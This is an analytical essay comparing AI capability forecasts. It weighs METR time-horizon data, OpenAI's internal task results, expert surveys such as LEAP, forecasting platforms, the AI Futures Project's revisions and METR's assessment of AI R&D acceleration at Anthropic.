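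Anthropic's internal use could still differ from its competitors'. According to The Rundown AI, the company said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, the index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The 26% figure cannot be converted into a success rate. Naam fairly complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

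The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Employees ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in another team's system or an experiment on data that no longer exist. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but a company's records contain many of them. If more than a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on less than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon would be zero. If 15% were impossible at every length, success on the rest would be 54% and 41% in October's two bands, and the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes instead of 16.

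That would halve Naam's ratio but not eliminate it. Naam could reasonably answer that real work includes bad requests, and that a good employee soon notices one and says so. But if OpenAI counts a correct refusal as a failure, it is penalising good judgment. A fair comparison would need the success rate of OpenAI's own researchers on the same requests.

The ratio may also overstate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, and both internal horizons fall in that range. If difficulty rises as little over that range for work at OpenAI, a slight improvement in AI could move the 80% horizon there from 12 minutes to 30, and the ratio would fall from 33 to 13.

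The other problem is that METR and OpenAI may be measuring different people's hours. METR timed professionals who were new to the code, and it found that such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. OpenAI estimated how long a request would take a person. If those estimates assume someone who already knows OpenAI's systems, each of its hours represents much more work than one of METR's. At a 50% success rate, METR's figure is 40 hours, about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2. A difference in familiarity could account for much of that gap, though familiarity probably matters less on long tasks.

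### A fixed lag or a widening gap

If horizons on real work are always 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, agents will reach each milestone on real work about five doublings later, because that is how long a horizon takes to grow 33-fold. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is a year and a half. Someone who trusted the trend and expected agents to complete five-week software projects 80% of the time in early 2028 would expect the same on real work in the second half of 2029, which is still much earlier than Karpathy's or Sutskever's dates.

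If the ratio is growing, no fixed delay is enough. Naam makes the stronger claim that it is growing, because he finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The skeptics' argument about training also suggests a growing ratio, since each month of reinforcement learning would improve performance on scorable tasks more than on the rest.

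Applying the two-band calculation to OpenAI's published percentages gives a 50% horizon of roughly 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slightly slower than the slow end of METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At a 50% success rate, the gap between real work and METR's tasks may therefore be constant or widening slightly. The horizon on real work would reach 200 hours in autumn 2028 if it kept pace with METR's central estimate, or in mid-2029 if it kept doubling every five months.

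At 80%, the choice matters a great deal, and small errors can change the result substantially. The table shows how the calculation changes under different assumptions. Its last column assumes each growth rate continues unchanged, so it should not be read as a forecast.

| Assumption | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time | Reaches 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's percentages are exact | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |
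| October's success rate on 4-to-8-hour tasks was 30%, not 35% | 13 minutes | 36 minutes | 4.7 months | Early 2030 |
| 15% of requests were impossible in both months | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7.3 months | End of 2031 |

The first row supports Naam, because an 80% horizon that doubles every 19 months is falling far behind METR's trend. But lowering one estimated success rate by five percentage points removes nearly all of the slowdown, which helps the optimists' case. Worse results on the longer tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 80% at a longer task length. The method's output deserves little confidence, because an agent can get a longer horizon by failing more often.

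The third row shows that impossible requests affect the growth rate more than the level. These requests put a ceiling on the success rate. As agents approach it, further improvement raises the success rate less and less, and the 80% horizon appears to stall. A fixed share of impossible requests could therefore widen the gap at 80% even if the agents are improving as fast as before.

Errors in METR's horizons matter less here. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but would barely change the doubling time. Such an error would put Naam's ratio anywhere from 14 to 76 and change the length of a fixed lag by a few months, but it couldn't make a constant gap look like a widening one.

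The autumn's evidence therefore shows convincingly that agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, and that they have improved quickly at the work OpenAI's researchers give them. It doesn't show whether reliable performance on such work is falling further behind. For tasks that mainly require judgment, the only evidence is METR's verbal grades and the opinions of people who work with the agents, which don't provide even a rough growth rate.

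OpenAI could learn much more from data it already has. It could take several hundred requests from March, restore the files as they were, remove the requests that its researchers agree nobody could have completed, and run each new model on the same set. Researchers' changing habits would no longer affect the trend, and with enough short tasks in the set, OpenAI could measure an 80% horizon directly instead of extrapolating one from tasks that take hours. Experts would still need time to judge the results, and for choices such as which experiment to run first, they would have to wait months to see which agent had chosen well.

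## How expert timelines compare with other signals

Nobody has measured how fast agents are improving at work that needs judgment, so any predicted date for an automated researcher or office worker rests partly on opinion. The named experts' dates range from 2027 to 2045. Surveys, forecasting platforms, quantitative models and the results of earlier forecasts help show how much to trust those dates. But forecasts are comparable only if they concern the same milestone, and few of these signals concern long-horizon planning specifically.

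### Surveys and the wording of their questions

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Their predicted dates are now mostly of historical interest, but the survey is still the best demonstration of how much a question's wording affects the answers. It asked about two versions of human-level AI. According to VentureBeat's summary, "high-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" means that they can do the same for every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

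An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be about the same. One possible explanation for the 69-year gap is that respondents took "task" to mean a short, separate piece of work and "occupation" to mean years of connected work. If so, the gap is partly a crude measure of how much harder researchers think long-horizon work is. The survey can't confirm this, and some respondents may have been considering whether employers would hand over whole jobs, which wasn't the question.

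The answers also changed a great deal between surveys. A prediction-market page, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, lists the median for full automation as 2164 in the 2022 survey. The median was 48 years earlier in the next survey, fourteen months later. The medians also depend on the analyst. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must make several judgment calls to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

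The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its 2025 panel on the future of the field. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question didn't specify a date, so the result doesn't establish that respondents expected long timelines, although people cite it as evidence that they did. Someone who expects a breakthrough next year could answer "very unlikely" and still forecast AGI by 2029. Hassabis, for example, said in January 2026 that AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs, and he now expects it within three years. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach, since large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had been used in commercial models for only a few months when the panel reported.

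The more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

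The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at around 2057, though combining medians from separate questions is only approximate. Panelists also had to forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date. Questions of this type are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after critics showed that it had misdescribed one.

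LEAP's definition is close enough to the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone for a fair comparison. The project's milestone requires AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is if anything harder to meet. The project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Definitions don't explain a difference that large. The panel's median is also later than the dates given by the people usually quoted against short timelines. Karpathy's date was about 2035 and Sutskever's range ended at 2045, so the public debate is mostly among people who expect AGI earlier than the typical panelist does.

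Who counts as an expert may partly explain the difference. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists. The others were staff at policy think tanks (the largest group), economists and people in industry. Economists may well be better judges of whether AI can take over an occupation, but most of the panel has no special knowledge of how agents work.

### The survey question closest to long-horizon planning

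LEAP panelists also forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. This question, based on METR's time horizon, is closer to long-horizon planning than any question about AGI. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

The panelists' forecasts were probably all too late. METR's November 2026 results suggest that the 80% horizon is already between 7 and 10 hours. If it were only a tenth of the 50% horizon, as METR's curve implied for Opus 4.6, it would still be four hours, one doubling short of the target. The comparison is loose because the November suite differs from the one panelists had in mind, but the error would have to be large for 2030 to be plausible.

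The panel's short-range forecasts did no better. The three groups' median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

The same experts forecast eight-hour software tasks for 2030 and AGI for 2050, so they expected a long gap between AI doing a day's checkable work and doing a whole occupation. AI reached eight-hour tasks sooner than they expected, but this doesn't mean that AGI will come three or four years before 2050, because nothing has yet tested the twenty-year gap. Architectural skeptics and optimists disagree about that gap, so the panel's mistake weakens confidence in its forecasting more than it weakens the skeptical argument.

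### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast questions with published rules, is the most quoted forecasting platform. Longterm Wiki reports that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031, whereas their median estimate in 2020 was that AGI was 50 years away. The 2027 and 2031 figures were already circulating in early 2025, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2026.

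The platform's best-known AGI question is also a poor match for this dispute. To count as AGI, a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and get a robot to assemble a complicated model car. None of these is a long project, so a system could meet every condition and still be unable to finish a week's work. A system that had run a company's software migrations for a year could also fail, simply because it couldn't operate a robot.

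Forecasting platforms have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. This record is a reason to take platforms seriously on questions that resolve within months or a few years and resemble many earlier ones, but a much weaker reason to trust them on when something unprecedented will arrive.

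### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often and explained each revision. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors thought this the most likely course, but their median dates were later. Their forecasts since then mostly concern the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

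| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to METR's new task suite and newly tested models, which implied faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change rests more on impression than on measurement, and at a four-month doubling time it brings his forecast forward by about six months by itself.

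Not knowing which horizon to aim for was one reason the group looked for another method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $u_0$ today and the excess doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months

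$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a threshold of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the uplift from AI, which nobody has measured well. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and 4 gives September 2027. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and thought the staff survey in it showed little about risk, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions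 and framing.

In August, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines were slightly shorter than before. Less than three months later, all of the project's forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main finding, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that the company's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer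 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Reasonable changes to the analysis move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

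Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR reports that the company made them to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

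Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI, which is about 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model or the measurement is badly off, and the group mostly blamed the model, but the measurement is also suspect. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz, so there would be little to explain. METR's time horizons don't settle the matter, because the latest doubling time falls between two earlier estimates.

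The group then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher by several methods.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
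| Keep only those runs of the project's model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least three of the five methods use data about Anthropic. The last method also assumes a great deal about judgment. In its median run, the AI systems of September 2026 had the research taste of a median researcher, which is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's central estimate covers well-specified tasks, but a company that dismissed its researchers would also need AI to choose the tasks. The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but the forecast of a date in 2027 depends mainly on whether research judgment improves at the same pace.

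In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR itself concludes only that it is plausible Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, and it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The table lists some dated forecasts from both sides. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems with known answers, and the Millennium Prize problems are famous unsolved ones with a million-dollar reward each.

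| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: leading AI company's annualised revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| *A Bear Case*, March 2025: FrontierMath | Probably beaten by the end of 2025 | 40% then, 94% by September 2026 | Too fast |
| Todd, August 2025: FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
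| AI researchers, December 2024: a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | By 2025 | It didn't | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026: 50% time horizon | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too slow |

*AI 2027* is the most thoroughly graded forecast, although its own authors graded it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive in May 2028 at 65%, December 2027 at 75% and July 2027 at 90%.

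Those percentages are less exact than they look. The 65% comes from averaging by category, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75% and taking their median gives 84%. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the predicted pace when compared with the originally published curve, which contained an error, and 1.04 times when compared with the intended trajectory. Still, the scenario, which many readers dismissed as science fiction, has been wrong by less than a factor of two, and it underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

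Within weeks, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure was 40 hours, which matches the 80th percentile of her original forecast. Six more weeks of growth at the latest doubling time would bring it to only about 53 hours, so on present evidence her original forecast was too low and her revised one too high. The November suite has more open-ended tasks than the suite her prediction was based on, which may explain some of the shortfall.

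Thane Ruthenis's LessWrong post *A Bear Case* is the most detailed skeptical forecast from the same period. It predicted that no known method would lead to AGI and that reinforcement learning would not carry over much beyond easily verified work. It gave few dates, so little of it can be graded the way *AI 2027* was. Its forecast for when FrontierMath would be beaten can be graded if a score of 94% counts as beating it. Ruthenis allowed about nine and a half months and it took about eighteen, so progress was roughly half as fast as predicted. On this one measure, Ruthenis overestimated the pace of progress by more than *AI 2027* did.

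The forecast's other claims have fared worse or are still open. Ruthenis wrote that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough, a claim that is hard to defend after the Bun migration. Ruthenis also expected models to "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside the environments they trained in, but in ARC-AGI-3 they learned games they had never seen. Ruthenis doubted that longer reasoning would lead to maths being solved, and added that the rest of the forecast might be invalid if it did. According to Todd, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems by October 2026. Maths as a whole isn't solved, but these results come close to meeting that condition. It is still unclear whether training carries over to work that can't be verified, and the rough forecast of 5 to 15 years until AGI won't expire for years.

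Marcus also misjudged AI's progress in maths. Todd reports that Marcus called a July 2025 forecast of such progress by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy".

A public scorecard seems to point the other way, but it can only detect forecasts that were too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. The misses include Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. All five predictions have the form "AI will do this by that date", so they fail only if progress is slower than predicted. Comparing the predicted pace of progress with the actual pace treats both kinds of error alike. Todd found that what company leaders promised within six months tended to happen within six to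 eighteen months, which the ledger would record as repeated failures.

These records mostly cover maths, coding and revenue. They are a good reason to doubt forecasters who expected slow progress on checkable tasks, but they contain almost nothing about month-long projects that need judgment.

### What a wide spread can show

If one group gives even odds of automating white-collar work before 2028 and another gives a one-in-five chance by 2039, at least one of them is badly wrong. The spread doesn't show which, or that the truth lies in the middle. It also doesn't show that the event is far off, since people can disagree about something a year away.

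Some of the comparisons above come close to isolating a single cause of disagreement. In the 2023 survey, changing "task" to "occupation" produced forecasts 69 years apart from similar people with the same public evidence. Definitions alone can therefore produce a wider spread than the one among the named experts. When a forecast's terms are undefined, nobody can tell whether it disagrees with another. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes this complaint about the October 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what AGI is.

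The main change for the AI Futures Project between August and November was new evidence. AI company employees see such evidence before anyone else. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that this interpretation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Some of the gap between company employees and LEAP's panel may come from this earlier access, and that part should shrink as companies release results.

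Disagreement about whether a trend will hold is harder to remove. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead forecast the same milestone using the same model and data. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Their earliest dates differed by at most five months, and their latest by about forty years. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives several possible explanations for the jump in capability earlier in 2026. Growth would slow again if Anthropic had been catching up after a weak period or had spent its computing budget early, but the faster growth would continue if models had learned general skills as agents.

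Cotra describes another way the trend might break, this time upward. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide, but most projects that take a person months can be split among a team. If managing agents can do the splitting, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to keep projects of any size moving. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. People can accept every number in METR's chart and still disagree about whether agents could divide projects well enough.

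Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company or a forecasting group, and journalists are more likely to call someone who predicts a startling date. Academic surveys have the opposite bias if researchers who join the leading companies publish less and so drop out of the sample.

Forecasters also copy from each other, sometimes for good reasons. Kokotajlo lengthened one of his August estimates partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Cotra works at METR, whose chart drove the April revision and supplied LEAP's question, and Todd is a member of the panel he scored. When $n$ forecasters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as informative as

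$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With twelve forecasters and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), that is fewer than two.

The AI Futures Project's consensus on 2027 is an extreme case, since everyone in the group moved at once in response to one assessment of one company. The closest thing to an independent check is METR's calculation using every developer's models, which gave an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9.
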